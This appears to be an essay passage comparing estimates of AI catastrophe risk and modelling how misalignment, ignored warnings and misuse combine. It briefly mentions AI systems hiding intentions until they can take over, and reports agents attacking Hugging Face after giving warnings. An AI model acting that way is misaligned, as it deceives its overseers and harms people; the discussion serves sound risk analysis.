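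Two other comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

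| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe loss of power, no date | 5% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, 2026 | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% before, 70% after |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
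| Experts, 2026, if AI advances slowly | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI advances rapidly | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its high estimates are not surprising. The 2023 survey has problems too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern.

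The threshold for counting an event as a catastrophe affects the estimates at least as much as the choice of panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI would kill over 10% of people by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The Delphi panel's figure of 21.5% covers almost the same years, but it would include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. A low threshold also tends to make misuse look more important, because many people who could cause $100 billion of damage could not kill everyone.

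Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so we can't use past accuracy to decide which group to trust. Accuracy about the next three years is also weak evidence of accuracy about the rest of the century.

In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Klainerman (2026) reported in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10%. These estimates do not separate out the danger that comes from people.

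In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question and had each name the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, competition for 10%, failures within organisations for 1% and malicious use for almost none. These answers are poor evidence of what would actually cause a catastrophe, because the models were trained on what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Each model also had to choose a single cause, although a company that suppressed its employees' warnings and then lost control of its system would fit at least two of the categories.

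### Why one disaster can have two causes

Suppose a drunk driver crashes a car with worn brakes, and that he would have stopped in time if he had been sober or if the brakes had been sound. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of the crash the brakes caused. The same problem arises with AI, as an example with invented numbers shows:

- A powerful AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned.
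- If it is, there is a 50% chance that a warning appears in time.
- The people in charge disregard 40% of these warnings. When they heed one, they prevent the disaster.
- Independently of all this, there is a 2% chance that somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe.

The system is misaligned and gives no warning in 20% × 50% = 10% of cases. It is misaligned and gives a warning that people disregard in 20% × 50% × 40% = 4% of cases. Misalignment therefore leads to catastrophe in 14% of cases. Including the 2% risk from misuse, the total risk is 1 − (0.86 × 0.98) = 15.7%.

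The next table gives the total risk after removing one cause at a time.

| Change | Total risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | |
| Nobody disregards a warning | 11.8% | 3.9 |
| Nobody misuses AI | 14.0% | 1.7 |
| The system is never misaligned | 2.0% | 13.7 |

The three reductions add up to about 19 points, more than the total risk, because disasters that follow an ignored warning count towards two of them. Either better alignment or better judgement would prevent those disasters.

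As a result, this example can support apparently opposite conclusions. Perfect alignment would remove 87% of the risk, so one person could conclude that people hardly matter. Ending both misuse and the disregard of warnings would reduce the risk from 15.7% to 10%, so another could conclude that people are responsible for over a third of it. Both calculations are correct, but it is more useful for a government or company to ask how much a particular measure would reduce the total risk, and at what cost.

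### When disregarded warnings matter most

If m is the chance of dangerous misalignment, w the chance that a warning then appears, d the share of warnings that people disregard and u the chance of catastrophic misuse, the total risk is

R = 1 − [1 − m × (1 − w × (1 − d))] × (1 − u).

The next table changes some of these inputs and leaves the others as they were. All the numbers are again invented.

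| Case | Total risk | Nobody disregards a warning | No misuse | No misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15.7% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Warnings appear in 95% of cases, and people disregard 80% of them | 17.9% | 3.0% | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| Warnings appear in 10% of cases | 20.4% | 19.6% | 18.8% | 2.0% |
| Five companies each decide whether to heed the warning | 20.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
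| The chance of misalignment is 2% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

Most of the risk in the second row comes from people, who ignore most of the warnings that almost every dangerous system gives. Persuading them to listen would reduce the risk by nearly as much as solving alignment. In the third row, where warnings are rare, it would reduce the risk by less than one percentage point. MIRI argues that a misaligned system would behave well until it could take over. If MIRI is right, warnings would be rare, as in the third row, and even the most responsible executive would usually receive none.

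Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. OpenAI's agents gave several warnings before they attacked Hugging Face, but a more capable system might hide its intentions better. Nobody knows what share of warnings people disregard either, because we can't estimate it from the public record of AI companies.

The fourth row assumes that five companies have equally dangerous systems, that they all receive the same warning, and that any one of them could cause the catastrophe alone. If each independently has a 40% chance of ignoring the warning, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. Each company would have to reduce its chance to 10% to bring the total risk back to about where it started. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it makes rules that apply to every company more valuable than good judgement at one.

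In the model, heeding a warning always prevents the disaster, which is optimistic. A company might pause for a few months, fail to find the fault and release the system anyway. If heeding a warning works only half the time, the original total rises to 18.7%, and ending disregard of warnings reduces it by 2 percentage points instead of 3.9. Heeding a warning helps more if somebody knows how to fix the problem, so progress in alignment research would also make good judgement more useful.

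The model may also underestimate how much people matter, because their decisions affect more than the response to a warning. A careless company might spend little on alignment, run few tests and ignore most of the problems they reveal. Suppose its system has a 30% chance of being misaligned, a warning appears in 30% of those cases, and its leaders disregard 60% of the warnings. With misuse still at 2%, the total risk is 27.9%. For a careful company, the three figures might be 10%, 80% and 10%, giving a total of 4.7%. The difference of 23 percentage points comes from how people run the companies, even though nobody at either wants a catastrophe and a survey might classify most of the danger at both as misalignment.

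### When better alignment makes misuse easier

The examples so far treat misuse as independent of alignment, but a system that reliably obeys may be more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Suppose that better alignment reduces the chance of dangerous misalignment from 20% to 5% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. The total risk falls only from 15.7% to 13.2%, whereas it would have fallen to 5.4% if the chance of misuse had stayed at 2%. If the chance of misuse had risen above about 13%, better alignment would have increased the total risk.

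This improvement in alignment would also change priorities. Ending misuse would then cut the total risk from 13.2% to 3.5%, while getting everyone to heed warnings would cut it by less than one percentage point.

The increase in misuse risk depends partly on how many people can direct the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that each of them might try to use it to rule everyone else. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting this and succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 9.5% with 100 people and 0.5% with five.

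Developers and governments can also make misuse harder without making systems less aligned. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes scenarios in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Experts predicted that the risk of a human-caused epidemic would fall back close to its normal level if developers protected the most advanced models against jailbreaks and kept their weights private, and if companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers and orders.
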